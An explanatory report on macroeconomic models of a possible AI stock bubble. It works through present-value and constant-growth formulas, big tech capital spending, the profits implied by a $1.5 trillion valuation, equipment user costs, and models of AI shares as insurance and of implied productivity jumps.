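# Macroeconomic models of an AI bubble: growth, profits and the conditions for collapse

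## What counts as a bubble, and the AI boom in figures

Economists call an asset's price a bubble when it exceeds the value of the payments the asset will make to its owners. Historians use the word for the shares of trading companies around 1720, railways in the 1840s and internet firms in the late 1990s. Commentators now use it for firms that build or sell artificial intelligence. Investors value those firms far above what their current profits would justify, and a few large technology companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres and chips. Neither fact is enough to make a bubble, because large profits in the future could justify high prices today. Macroeconomists have built models to work out when high prices are justified, when a price can stay too high for years, and how a fall would affect everyone else.

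### Shares, dividends and the discount rate

A share is a claim to a fraction of a company. Its owner can get money from it by receiving cash from the company, usually as a dividend, or by selling the share. Companies also pay their owners by buying back shares, which the models generally group with dividends. Many young technology firms pay nothing for years, but people hold their shares because they expect payments later or expect to sell to someone who does.

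Money now is worth more than the same amount later because it can earn a return in the meantime. If investors can earn 8% a year elsewhere at similar risk, $100 today becomes $108 in a year, so a promise of $108 in a year is worth $100 today. Economists call this conversion discounting, and the $100 is the payment's present value. The 8% is the discount rate, written *r*, which is the yearly return investors require to hold the asset. It is usually higher for riskier assets.

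Now take an investor who means to buy a share today and sell it in a year. She will collect one dividend and one resale price, and she discounts both:

$$P_t = \frac{D_{t+1} + P_{t+1}}{1+r}$$

Here *P* is the price, *D* the dividend, and the subscript the year. If *r* is 8% and the share will pay $4 next year and then sell for $104, it is worth $108 divided by 1.08, or $100. Barlevy (2025), in *Why Bubbles Occur*, derives the rule from a choice between the share and a one-year loan that pays *r*. Nobody would hold the share if it earned less than the loan, and if it earned more, everybody would want it and its price would rise, so the two returns have to match.

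### Splitting the price in two

The rule explains today's price by next year's price, which only moves the problem along by a year. But next year's buyer is in the same position, so the same rule gives next year's price in terms of the price a year after that. Putting one equation into the other, and doing so *T* times, gives

$$P_t = \frac{D_{t+1}}{1+r} + \frac{D_{t+2}}{(1+r)^2} + \dots + \frac{D_{t+T}}{(1+r)^T} + \frac{P_{t+T}}{(1+r)^T}$$

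There are *T* dividends and one resale price, pushed *T* years into the future. Let *T* grow without limit and the price falls into two parts:

$$P_t = \underbrace{\sum_{s=1}^{\infty} \frac{D_{t+s}}{(1+r)^s}}_{\text{fundamental value}} + \underbrace{\lim_{T\to\infty}\frac{P_{t+T}}{(1+r)^T}}_{\text{bubble}}$$

An asset's fundamental value is the present value of all its future payments to its owners. The bubble is the value that the discounted resale price approaches as the resale date moves ever further into the future.

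The present value of the resale price usually falls towards zero as the resale date moves further into the future. For example, if a share pays $4 a year for ever and *r* is 8%, its fundamental value is 4 divided by 0.08, or $50. A growing dividend would make it worth more, because growth offsets part of the discounting. If the share always sells for $50, the resale price 30 years from now is worth about $5 today, and the price a century from now is worth two cents.

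Suppose instead that the same share sells for $60. A buyer needs an 8% return, or $4.80. The dividend provides $4, so the price has to rise by 80 cents, to $60.80. The fundamental value is still $50, so the $10 bubble has grown to $10.80. A year later it has to be $11.66. Barlevy subtracts the equation for the fundamental value from the equation for the price to show that, with a constant discount rate *r* and no uncertainty, the bubble grows at exactly the rate *r*. Discounting shrinks it at the same rate, so the present value of the bubble at any future date is $10.

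After 30 years, the share in this example costs about $151, and two thirds of that price is a bubble. The share still pays $4 a year, so its price-dividend ratio (the price divided by the yearly payment to owners) has risen from 15 to about 38. Yet every buyer during that time has earned the required 8%.

Real investors do not know future dividends, so the full version of the formula uses expected values. It also lets the discount rate vary with circumstances. Hirano, Kishi and Toda (2026), in *General-Purpose Technologies and Stock Market Bubbles*, write the one-period rule as

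$$P_t = E_t\left[\,m_{t+1}\,(D_{t+1} + P_{t+1})\,\right]$$

where *E* stands for the expectation given what people know at date *t*, and *m*, the stochastic discount factor, is a weight on each possible future. In standard models a dollar that arrives in a slump, when people have little to spend, gets a larger weight than a dollar that arrives in a good year. Iterating this rule gives the same two parts. The split always works, for a simple reason: each further dividend adds to the sum, and the sum can never exceed the price, so it settles at some number. The rest is the bubble, which may be zero but cannot be negative.

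The algebra does not give a figure for an asset's fundamental value. Barlevy uses the example of a house, whose fundamental value depends on the rent that people will pay at that spot in 20, 50 or 100 years. He concedes that working out fundamental value is often difficult "if not downright impossible", but defends the concept by comparing it to potential output, meaning what the economy would produce if prices adjusted freely. Central banks use potential output to guide policy even though nobody can observe it. Valuing an AI firm whose largest profits, if they come, are many years away is at least as hard as valuing a house.

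### Three meanings of "bubble"

*Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) lists six definitions of a financial bubble. Most of the argument about AI shares depends on three ideas of what a bubble is, and it matters which one a speaker means.

A rational bubble is the limiting resale term in the equation above, the part of a price that exceeds fundamental value even though all investors are rational and share the same beliefs. In the $60 example, each buyer knowingly pays more than the dividends are worth and earns 8% because the next buyer will do the same. Much of the theory of rational bubbles is about the conditions under which an economy can keep supplying such buyers.

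Belief-driven overvaluation occurs when only mistaken or overly optimistic expectations support a price, and it doesn't require an endless chain of resale. Suppose investors expect the company to pay $6 a year forever when the evidence supports $4. Discounting at 8%, they arrive at $75 and pay it, believing that this is the fundamental value. At $4 a year the value would be $50, so $25 of the price rests on their error and will disappear with it. Overvaluation can also come from disagreement, since a trader may pay more than she thinks a share is worth if she expects to sell it to someone more optimistic. Barlevy thinks such differences in belief matter more than irrationality, because rational people with different information can also disagree.

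The remaining meaning is statistical. Econometricians look for explosive price paths, in which the price pulls away from its earlier level at an accelerating pace. The $10 bubble above follows such a path, adding 80 cents in its first year and about $7.45 in its thirtieth. Tests can date such episodes in real price data, but Wang and Chen point out that they cannot prove anybody was irrational. The tests also cannot establish that the price was too high, since a few years of accelerating dividends could raise a fundamental value in much the same way.

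A share can also be overpriced without a rational bubble. The investors who wrongly expect $6 a year pay a constant $75 until they correct their forecast. The share is overpriced by 50% throughout, but a test for explosive prices would not detect this because the price stays flat.

### Why a useful technology can be overpriced

There could be an AI bubble even though the technology works. People who doubt that there is one often cite the technology's success, but its benefit to the public is different from what shareholders of the firms that introduce it receive. Competition may force prices down until customers keep most of the gain, or the profit may go to a firm that does not exist yet. Wang and Chen name depreciation, energy costs, competition and customer adoption as the hurdles between AI investment and lasting cash flow, and none of these has much to do with how capable the models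 are.

Investors can overpay for a company just by expecting its profits too early. A company that will pay its owners $10 a year forever, starting next year, is worth $125 at a discount rate of 8%. If the payments start ten years later than that, it is worth about $58. Investors who expected the payments a decade too early would therefore pay more than twice what the shares were worth, even if they were right about the technology and the size of the profits.

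In past booms, useful technologies have coincided with overvalued shares. Hirano and colleagues cite the bicycle mania of the 1890s, which followed the invention of the pneumatic tyre, later an important part of cars and aircraft. They also cite the Radio Corporation of America, the emblematic technology stock of the 1920s, whose shares collapsed at the end of the decade. Wang and Chen note that search, online shopping and cloud computing became central to the economy, yet many of the internet firms listed in the late 1990s were wildly overvalued relative to the cash they eventually produced.

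A share price that looks absurd next to this year's profit may be about right if profits are going to multiply. When a share costs more than an analyst's estimate of its fundamental value, either the market or the estimate is wrong, and the analyst can't tell which from the price alone. It also helps to consider firms separately. Wang and Chen divide the AI business into layers such as chips, cloud services, data centres, models and applications, and find a much stronger case for overvaluation among application firms with thin profits than among chip makers that already earn a great deal.

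### Why a crash does not prove a bubble

In everyday speech, a bubble is a price that shot up and then collapsed. The economic historian Charles Kindleberger defined it similarly in 1978, as a rapid and unsustainable rise that ends in an implosion. The word "unsustainable" is a problem because, as Barlevy objects, one event may have raised demand for the asset and a later event may have lowered it, in which case nothing was wrong with the price at either date.

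A price can fall because the bubble bursts, because investors expect smaller payments, or because the discount rate rises. If *r* rises from 8% to 10% in the example of the $4 share, its fundamental value drops from $50 to $40, a fall of 20% without any bubble or bad news about the company. In some models, investors gradually learn how profitable a new technology is, and share prices soar and crash while always remaining equal to fundamental value.

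Sharp rises in share prices do not reliably end in crashes. Barlevy reports a count by Greenwood and colleagues (2019), who searched US industry returns from 1928 to 2012 for cases in which an industry's shares had more than doubled within two years, had beaten the market by more than 100%, and were not just recovering from an earlier slump. They found 40. In 21 of them, the shares fell by at least 40% within two years of the surge. In the other 19, they kept rising, by 46% on average over the next two years. A boom of this kind is therefore a warning of a crash, at roughly even odds, but far from proof that one is coming. The absence of a crash also doesn't prove that there was no bubble, since some models contain bubbles that never burst.

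This applies to the drop in AI-related shares in the autumn of 2026. Herrera (2026) reported in *Amazon shares sink as spending on AI overshadows growth in cloud unit* that Amazon's shares fell in late October over its spending on AI. The fall could be the end of an overvaluation, or it could be an ordinary response to the news that Amazon will spend more of its cash on buildings and chips before any of it reaches shareholders.

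### The size of the investment boom

AI spending is easier to measure than the fundamental value of the firms doing it. Capital expenditure is spending on long-lived assets such as data centres, chips and power supply, and five American companies account for most AI-related capital expenditure. In June 2026, Wachter and Wachter collected these companies' figures from annual reports and earnings statements for *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (2026). The companies have since revised their plans, so the table has two columns for 2026. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

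| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (June forecast) | 2026 (October update) | 2027 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 64 | 53 | 83 | 132 | 200 | 220 | 285 |
| Alphabet (Google) | 31 | 32 | 53 | 91 | 180 | 195–205 | 255 |
| Microsoft | 24 | 28 | 44 | 65 | 175 | 170 | 250 |
| Meta | 31 | 28 | 39 | 72 | 135 | 135–145 | 195 |
| Oracle | 5 | 9 | 7 | 21 | 65 | 65 | 105 |
| Total | 155 | 150 | 226 | 381 | 755 | 785–805 | 1,090 |
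| Ratio to US GDP | 0.6% | – | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.4% | about 2.5% | 3.4% |

The October figures for the four largest spenders come from the scoreboard of company guidance that Fitzgerald (2026) keeps in *Follow the CAPEX*. Holloway (2026), in *Oracle Q1 Results*, reported that Oracle told investors in September to expect $90–95 billion, but that is for the financial year ending in May 2027. Wachter and Wachter assign Oracle's spending to the calendar year in which its financial year ends, so the new guidance belongs in the 2027 column and their 2026 figure stays the same. Counting it as 2026 spending instead gives a total of $810–835 billion. A July estimate from the data company FactSet, cited in EconoTimes' *Big Tech Earnings Put AI Returns in Focus Ahead of Fed Decision* (2026), was close to $800 billion, though it included customer prepayments.

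By any of these counts, the companies are spending about twice as much as in 2025 and more than three times as much as in 2024. Wachter and Wachter compare this with the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s, when investment peaked at about 1.5% of GDP. Spending on the AI build-out was just below that share in 2025 and is now far above it.

The last row of the table indicates scale, but it isn't a share of the American economy, because the company totals are global and GDP counts only what the United States produces. Spending on a data centre in Ireland, for example, is included in the company totals even though the data centre adds nothing to US GDP. The totals also include spending unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, and omit smaller builders such as xAI and four specialist data-centre firms, whose combined capital expenditure Wachter and Wachter put at about $38 billion in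 2025. Microsoft and Meta also include some lease payments that the other companies leave out.

GDP for 2025 to 2027 is a projection that assumes growth of 3% a year in current dollars, which now looks low for 2026. According to BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), output grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter even after adjustment for inflation, so the true ratio for the year is probably a little below 2.5%.

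The 2027 figures are the least certain. None of the five companies had yet given formal guidance for that year, so Wachter and Wachter estimated each figure from signed contracts, lease commitments and revenue forecasts. In October, Amazon said that it would spend "meaningfully more" in 2027 than in 2026, and Alphabet said that its spending would "increase significantly", but neither gave an amount. Oracle gave a range of $90–95 billion, which is below the $105 billion in the table.

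## How much future profit a valuation requires

Spending on this scale pays off for shareholders only if large profits follow. Investors can work out how large by using the present-value formula to calculate what payments would justify a share's price. This requires a growth forecast, and small changes in the forecast change the answer a lot.

### The constant-growth formula

Suppose a share will pay a dividend *D* next year, and later dividends grow at a rate *g* for ever. Next year's buyer will face the same prospects as today's, except that every payment will be larger by the factor 1 + *g*. She will therefore pay *P*(1 + *g*), and the one-period pricing rule becomes

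$$P = \frac{D + P(1+g)}{1+r}$$

Multiplying both sides by 1 + *r* and collecting the terms in *P* gives

$$P = \frac{D}{r-g}$$

The derivation leaves out rational bubbles, which would have to grow at *r* and not at *g*.

The ratio of a share's price to next year's dividend depends only on the gap between the discount rate *r* and the growth rate *g*, and when the gap is small, the ratio is very sensitive to it. At a discount rate of 8%, a share whose dividend never grows is worth 12.5 times next year's dividend. With permanent growth of 6% it is worth 50 times the dividend, and with growth of 5% only 33 times. Lowering growth from 6% to 5% therefore cuts the price by a third, and so does raising the discount rate from 8% to 9% while growth stays at 6%.

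Wachter and Wachter apply the formula to the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. In May 2026 the index cost about 94 times its yearly dividends, a dividend yield of 1.06%. They put the required return at about 8% a year after inflation: the 2.7% yield on inflation-protected government bonds plus 5% for the risk of holding shares. Dividends would then have to grow by about 7% a year after inflation, forever. If companies also return an equal amount through share buybacks, the yield is about 2.1% and the required growth is closer to 6%, still far above any rate a rich economy has sustained.

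### Why fast growth has to end

If *g* reaches *r*, the payments grow as fast as discounting shrinks them, and the formula gives an infinite price. No company can grow that fast forever. If a company's profits equal 0.5% of national income and grow by 20% a year while the economy grows by 5%, they will exceed the whole of national income in about 40 years. Selling abroad raises the limit, but profits growing at that rate would still reach it eventually.

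Analysts therefore forecast a fast phase, year by year, and end it with a slower one. The method, which Wang and Chen recommend for AI companies, gives

$$P = \frac{C_1}{1+r} + \frac{C_2}{(1+r)^2} + \dots + \frac{C_T + V}{(1+r)^T}$$

where *C* is free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment, and *V* is the terminal value, meaning what the company is worth when the fast phase ends in year *T*.

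Suppose a share will pay a $1 dividend next year, and its dividends grow by 20% a year up to the tenth and by 4% a year after that. At a 10% discount rate, the share is worth about $48, of which $34 comes from dividends after year ten. If later growth is 3% instead of 4%, the value drops to $43. If the fast phase lasts for fifteen dividends, the value rises to $80. So a lot of the disagreement about AI shares is about how long rapid growth can last. Uncertainty about growth can itself raise a share's value.

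### A $1.5 trillion company that pays nothing for ten years

Combs (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX* that Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. If a company with that valuation pays its owners nothing for ten years, their whole return has to come from a higher share price. For them to earn 10% a year, the company must be worth $1.5 trillion × 1.10¹⁰, or about $3.9 trillion, in year ten. If investors will then pay 20 times its yearly profit, that profit has to be about $195 billion.

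The other rows of the table each change the first row in the way described.

| Assumptions | Value the company must reach | Yearly profit it then needs |
|---|---|---|
| 10% return, profit in year 10, final multiple of 20 | $3.9 trillion | $195 billion |
| 15% return | $6.1 trillion | $303 billion |
| Profit arrives five years late | $6.3 trillion | $313 billion |
| 15% return and five years late | $12.2 trillion | $610 billion |
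| Final multiple of 15 | $3.9 trillion | $259 billion |
| Final multiple of 30 | $3.9 trillion | $130 billion |
| 3% more shares every year | $5.2 trillion | $261 billion |

For comparison, *‘Most ridiculous IPO of 2026’* (Dina, 2026) gives the latest twelve months' after-tax operating profit as $184 billion for the chip maker Nvidia and $136 billion for Apple. The $195 billion is in year-ten dollars, however, and equals about $152 billion in today's dollars if inflation is 2.5% a year.

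The required profit is also an average over all possible outcomes. If investors think the company has a 50% chance of making no profit, it has to make about $390 billion when it succeeds. Some investors allow for failure by forecasting only the successful case and discounting it at a higher rate. Over ten years, discounting at 15% instead of 10% has the same effect as assuming a 64% chance of success.

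The final multiple also implies a forecast of growth. If the company pays out all its profit from year ten onwards, a multiple of 20 and a 10% return imply growth of just under 5% a year for ever, which is roughly how fast a healthy economy grows in current dollars. At a 15% return, the same multiple implies growth of 9.5% a year for ever, which is impossible. The 15% rows make sense only if investors accept a lower return once the company matures.

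Analysts often take the profit multiple from today's market. Aswath Damodaran, who teaches finance at New York University, distinguishes intrinsic valuation, which estimates fundamental value, from relative valuation, which is based on what investors pay for comparable assets. Using a multiple from current technology shares introduces relative valuation into an intrinsic estimate. If those shares are overpriced, the multiple is too high and the estimate of required profit is too low.

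Bernstein and Cummings (2026), in *The Fantastical Promises of a $2 Trillion IPO*, borrow a multiple in this way. They wrote before Anthropic's listing, when people expected a valuation of up to $2 trillion, and asked what revenue the company would need by 2031. They assumed a 10% annual return, a multiple of 21.3 from the S&P technology sector, and a net profit of 23.7 cents on each dollar of revenue. Their answer is $519 billion a year, more than 14 times Google's revenue five years after its own listing, adjusted for inflation. But the inputs they list give about $638 billion. At 10% a year, $2 trillion grows to $3.2 trillion in five years, which requires $151 billion of profit at their multiple.

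Dina describes a more detailed calculation by the research firm New Constructs, which found that a $2 trillion price required $358 billion of after-tax operating profit in 2035, on revenue of $3.6 trillion. In its weakest scenario, Anthropic makes a profit of $89 billion in 2035 and is worth only $144 billion today. That valuation looks harsh, because at a multiple of 20 and a 10% return, the same profit would support a price of about $755 billion. New Constructs must be assuming much heavier investment along the way, a lower final multiple or a higher required return. In its middle scenario, where revenue grows by 36% a year from 2028 instead of 20%, the company is worth $1.1 trillion.

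Large swings in the share price are unsurprising when estimates differ this much. Anthropic's shares were offered at $83 and reached $114.99 on their first day of trading (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). On the assumptions in the table's first row, that rise increased the required profit from $195 billion to about $270 billion within hours. Six days later the shares had fallen below the offer price (Chittum, *Wall Street calls Anthropic ‘a steal’ and ‘generational opportunity’*, 2026). By 2 December they had risen 34% in a week (Moadel, *Anthropic Just Rallied 34% in a Week*, 2026). Modest revisions to long-run growth or to the required return could produce moves of this size.

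### The cost of issuing new shares

A company that makes no profit for years usually has to raise money. When it sells new shares, its existing owners get a smaller fraction of later profit. If the number of shares grows by 3% a year, someone who owns 1% of the company today will own 0.74% in ten years. For her to earn 10% a year, the company's profit has to reach $261 billion, instead of the $195 billion required if it sold no new shares.

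Selling shares at a fair price does not make the existing owners poorer, because the company gets cash in exchange. But the new investors also want a 10% return. CBS News reported that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its offering. A company that raised $80 billion at the end of each of its first five years would need about $39 billion of extra yearly profit by year ten.

A company with a high share price can raise money while giving up less ownership. *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) describes a deal in which $11 billion would have bought less than 1% of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. At a quarter of that valuation, the same amount would have bought about 3.5%.

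### What equipment has to earn

The same reasoning sets a minimum for each chip and data centre. Suppose a company spends $1 on equipment that loses a fraction *δ* of its value each year. A year later, the company has whatever the equipment earned, *R*, and equipment worth 1 − *δ*. The purchase breaks even if

$$1 = \frac{R + (1-\delta)}{1+r}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad R = r + \delta$$

The user cost of capital, *r* + *δ*, is the gross return a unit of capital must earn each year to cover the required return *r* and depreciation *δ*.

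Wachter and Wachter assume a 15% required return on AI equipment, after inflation, and 25% annual depreciation, which corresponds to a useful life of four years for servers and AI chips. Under these assumptions, $1 trillion of equipment must earn $400 billion a year before depreciation. Of that, $250 billion replaces equipment that has worn out or become outdated, and $150 billion goes to investors. Revenue must be higher than $400 billion because it also has to cover electricity, staff and other running costs.

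A longer life helps a great deal:

| Useful life | Yearly depreciation | Required earnings on $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 33% | $483 billion |
| 4 years | 25% | $400 billion |
| 6 years | 17% | $317 billion |
| 10 years | 10% | $250 billion |
| 20 years | 5% | $200 billion |

The table assumes that the company keeps replacing equipment as it loses value. Without replacement, equipment that depreciates at 25% a year is worth $750 billion after one year and has to earn only $300 billion in the second. If chips instead work equally well for exactly four years and are then worthless, they have to earn about $350 billion in each of those years.

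The five big spenders expect to invest roughly $800 billion in 2026. At a user cost of 40%, that investment would have to earn $320 billion in its first full year. This estimate is probably too high, because part of the money goes into buildings and power supply that last for decades. If 60% of it bought four-year equipment and 40% bought twenty-year buildings, the required earnings would be $256 billion.

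Nobody knows how long the current chips will stay useful. A chip may be able to run for six years but stop being worth running sooner if newer chips do the same work with less electricity. Reported profits depend on the lifespan a company assumes. A company that spreads the cost of $1 trillion of chips over six years reports $83 billion less depreciation a year than one that spreads it over four, although both have spent the same cash.

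Equipment that earns exactly its user cost is worth only what it cost. Shareholders who pay far more for a company than it has spent on its equipment are counting on profits above the user cost, which competitors have a strong incentive to capture.

### How AI can be useful without being profitable

Suppose AI can do a job with $5 of computing that now takes $100 of staff time. Each job done this way saves $95. A single seller could charge $99 and keep nearly all of the saving. Two sellers with equally good models will undercut each other until the price is close to $5, and then the customers keep the saving. If those customers compete with one another, they pass it on in the prices of their own products. Productivity rises by the same amount in every case, but competing sellers may not even recover what they spent on training their models.

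The Economic Policy Institute, an American think tank, says in *An Overview of the Macroeconomics of AI in the U.S.* that AI "could be a huge productivity boost and yet fail to generate profits", and that this would be a very good outcome for most people in the long run.

Revenue can grow while profits shrink. Suppose a developer sells 100 units of AI output at $10 each and spends $5 on computing for each unit. Its revenue is $1,000, and $500 is left after computing costs. A year later, the price has halved to $5, the computing cost per unit has fallen to $4, and customers buy 300 units. Revenue has risen to $1,500, but the amount left after computing costs has fallen to $300.

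Computing costs matter more for AI than for most software because each answer uses chips and electricity, while another copy of an ordinary program costs almost nothing. The data company PitchBook (2026) estimated that an earlier Anthropic valuation of $965 billion required revenue of $345–450 billion in 2030 and a gross margin of 40–50%. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers. With a gross margin below 35%, PitchBook's estimate of fair value fell by 70–81%. A small change in gross margin can have such a large effect because the company must also pay for research, sales and administration. If those take 30% of revenue, operating profit falls from 15% of revenue at a gross margin of 45% to 5% at a gross margin of 35%.

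Long computing contracts hurt profits more if prices fall, because a company bound by them can't cut its costs as fast as a rival cuts its prices. Bernstein and Cummings found in Anthropic's share registration that the company had committed to $795 billion of computing over ten years, $516 billion of which it generally could not cancel. New Constructs thinks cheaper rivals already exist, and argues that open models, which anyone can download and run, make it hard for developers of closed models to earn a profit.

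Competition may also lead firms to overspend. Wachter and Wachter cite a 1980 result by Dasgupta and Stiglitz, who showed that when the winner of a research race takes everything, the competitors together invest more than would be best for them as a group. If a market is worth $1 trillion to whoever wins it, and five firms each believe they have a 40% chance, each would be willing to spend up to $400 billion. Together they could spend $2 trillion to win a $1 trillion market, even if all five are right about the technology.

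### The case for lasting profits

This kind of competition needs several sellers with similar products, and parts of the AI business have few sellers. Wang and Chen point to the high margins and "bottleneck rents" of the largest infrastructure firms. A bottleneck rent is the extra profit from owning something scarce that everyone else needs, such as the best AI chips. It can last for years if rivals are slow to catch up or build factories.

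The cost of entry gives model developers a different defence. Suppose customers pay $300 billion a year above running costs, split evenly among the developers, and each developer must spend $100 billion a year to keep its model at the frontier. Two developers would make $50 billion each. A third would reduce everyone's profit to zero, so it might well stay out. Customers who have built software and habits around one model may also be reluctant to switch for a slightly lower price. PitchBook put Anthropic's gross margin at about 44% in the second quarter of 2026, within the range its valuation required, so falling prices had not wiped out the margin by then. The analysts quoted by Chittum add that AI adoption is only beginning.

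These arguments support some AI valuations better than all of them together. A chip maker's rent is a cost to the companies that buy its chips. Scarce, expensive chips reduce the profits of model developers and cloud companies, while a fall in chip prices would reduce the profits of chip makers. An investor who values every layer of the industry as if it will keep its margin is probably counting some of the same money twice.

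### AI shares as insurance against lost wages

Every figure for required profit depends on the discount rate, and investors might have a reason to accept a lower rate for AI shares. Chen (2026), in *Hedging the Singularity*, starts from people's fear that AI will take their incomes. They can buy AI shares as a hedge, because the shares would pay the most if that happened. People accept poor average returns on insurance, and might accept lower returns on AI shares for the same reason.

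Chen's model includes a small chance each year of a "singularity", a sudden jump in AI productivity. When it happens, total consumption rises by 50%, but the typical household's share of it halves, so the household consumes 25% less. Owners of private AI firms get the rest. The dividends of listed AI companies rise from 15% to 32% of the economy, and because the economy is also larger, they become 3.2 times as big. Other companies' dividends rise by only 20%.

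The household also values money more when it is poorer. Chen assumes that the value of an extra dollar varies with consumption to the power of −4, so after a 25% loss, a dollar is worth 0.75⁻⁴, or about 3.2 times as much as before. AI shares also pay out 3.2 times as much when this loss occurs.

If the yearly probability of a singularity is 1%, AI shares in Chen's model trade at 26.5 times their dividends and other shares at 13.3 times. At 0.5% the ratios are 15.5 and 11.1, and at 0.1% they are almost the same. Part of the gap exists because AI dividends grow faster on average. The rest exists because investors accept a lower return on AI shares in exchange for insurance. Chen's assumptions imply an expected return of about 7.3% a year on AI shares and 9.9% on other shares. If investors required 9.9% on both, AI shares would trade at about 17 times their dividends.

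A 2.6-point difference in the required return has a large effect over ten years. If investors in the $1.5 trillion company required 7.4% a year instead of 10%, and the final multiple stayed at 20, the company would need about $153 billion of profit in year ten instead of $195 billion.

The premium depends on households having no better insurance. In the model, they cannot buy founders' stakes, shares in private companies or shares in firms that do not exist yet. If they could, they would own part of what displaced them, and most of the premium would disappear. By that logic, the premium should shrink a little each time a large AI company goes public. Government transfers to people who lose out would also reduce it. The risk of extinction lowers it too, because shares would be worthless if everyone died. With a 20% chance that a singularity kills everyone, the ratio for AI shares falls from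 26.5 to 20.5.

The size of the effect depends on two assumptions that may not hold. The first is that the investors who set share prices are the ones who would lose their incomes, but wealthy people own most shares and depend less on wages. The second is that listed AI companies would keep their profits after a singularity, which competition or taxes could prevent. Chen compares the model with the technology-heavy Nasdaq index, which has risen about 50% more than the S&P 500 since 2015, but concedes that earnings growth explains part of the difference. AI agents wrote most of the paper to Chen's specification, and Chen's preface warns that a proposition about blocking AI development is wrong as stated, though this error does not affect the model's share prices.

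Wachter and Wachter reach the opposite conclusion about required returns. In their model, the possibility of further AI booms adds about three percentage points to the extra return investors want for holding shares. A boom makes the economy richer and the typical investor benefits, so shares pay the most when investors need the money least. With a required return of 13%, the $1.5 trillion company would need about $255 billion of profit in year ten. The right figure is nearer to that if the people who set share prices expect an AI boom to leave them richer, and nearer to $153 billion if they expect it to leave them poorer.

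## What AI investment implies about expected productivity

Managers of AI firms also forecast what AI will earn, and they act on those forecasts when they buy chips and data centres. If they buy equipment only when they expect it to cover its cost, an outsider can infer from their spending how much they must expect the technology to improve. Economists call this method revealed preference. Jessica Wachter, a finance professor at the Wharton School, and her brother Jonathan, of the investment firm Point72, apply it to the five big spenders. The Wachters find that the companies' investment up to 2027 makes sense only if productivity in the AI sector has risen to about 2.7 times its earlier level.

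### Why higher productivity calls for more capital

Their model divides the economy into an AI sector and everything else. Each sector's output *Y* depends on its productivity *z* and its capital *K*:

$$Y = z^{1-\alpha}K^{\alpha}$$

Economists call this a Cobb-Douglas production function. The exponent *α* is capital's share of output, which Wachter and Wachter set at one third. If a sector doubles its capital while its productivity stays the same, output rises by only 26%, so each new data centre adds less than the one before. An extra dollar of capital adds

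$$\alpha\left(\frac{z}{K}\right)^{1-\alpha}$$

to yearly output. Firms keep investing until this return has fallen to the user cost of capital, which is 40% a year for AI equipment on the assumptions used earlier. The return depends only on the ratio of productivity to capital. If productivity rises to 2.7 times its old level, capital also has to rise to 2.7 times its old level before the return is back at 40%. The growth of the capital stock therefore gives the growth of productivity, whatever return investors require, as long as that return hasn't changed.

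Productivity in the AI sector stays constant in most years. Each year there is a probability *p* of a jump, which multiplies it by a factor written $e^{\xi}$. The other sector has no jumps. Firms must choose next year's capital before they know whether a jump will happen, so a higher chance of one makes them build in advance:

$$K^* = z\left(\frac{\alpha\left[(1-p) + p\,e^{(1-\alpha)\xi}\right]}{r+\delta}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

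With a factor of 2.7 and a 50% chance of a jump, firms want about 78% more capital than they would if no jump were possible.

When a jump happens, output immediately rises by 93% because existing equipment becomes more productive, then reaches 2.7 times its pre-jump level once firms have added the extra capital.

### Working backwards from $2,452 billion

In 2022, before the surge, the five companies invested $155 billion. Wachter and Wachter assume that this was just enough to replace equipment as it lost value. At 25% depreciation, the companies must have owned 155/0.25 = $620 billion of capital. Their investment from 2024 to 2027, including the estimate for 2027, totals $2,452 billion.

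The model treats all this spending as the response to a single jump that happened before 2024. In the first year, firms replace a quarter of the old capital and build up to the new level. In each of the next three years they replace a quarter of the larger stock. Total investment is then

$$2{,}452 = 620\left[0.25 + (e^{\xi}-1) + 3\times 0.25\,e^{\xi}\right]$$

and solving for the factor gives

$$e^{\xi} = \frac{2{,}452/620 + 0.75}{1.75} \approx 2.69$$

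The arithmetic is simple enough to repeat with other inputs:

| Change to the inputs | Implied productivity factor |
|---|---|
| None | 2.69 |
| October 2026 spending plans replace the June forecast | 2.72–2.73 |
| Spending in 2027 stays at the $755 billion forecast for 2026 | 2.38 |
| Depreciation of 15% instead of 25% | 2.22 |
| Firms do all their catching up in 2027 | 3.95 |
| Half of the 2022 spending had nothing to do with AI and has not changed since | 4.38 |

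The model puts the spending in the wrong years. It assumes that firms invest about $1.2 trillion in 2024 and $417 billion in each later year, but actual investment started at $226 billion and has accelerated. With this accelerating investment and 25% depreciation, the capital stock reaches about $2.2 trillion at the end of 2027, or 3.5 times the original $620 billion. In slides from May 2026, Wachter and Wachter themselves put the factor at 3.4–5.0 if the catch-up comes late.

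The 15% depreciation rate allows for longer-lived buildings and power supply. Wachter and Wachter calculate a factor of 2.22 at this lower rate but still keep 2.69 as their main estimate for it, because they regard the factor as a real feature of the technology. That is hard to accept, since they have no measurement of the factor apart from this formula.

The formula also treats every extra dollar as extra capital, but some of the money only covers higher prices. Meta, for example, attributed part of an increase in its 2026 spending forecast to more expensive components. To that extent, companies are getting less equipment than the formula assumes, so the implied factor is too high.

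### Three scenarios for 2030

Firms might expect more jumps after the first. Wachter and Wachter assume a 50% chance of another in 2029 and again in 2030, each as large as the first. They choose 50% because a yes-or-no event is most uncertain when its odds are even. Two coin flips give three scenarios:

| Scenario | Further jumps | Probability | AI share of output | GDP gain from AI | Yearly AI investment afterwards |
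|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 8.0% | 5.4% | $441 billion |
| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 19.0% | 19.7% | $1,186 billion |
| Singularity | 2 | 25% | 38.7% | 58.2% | $3,192 billion |

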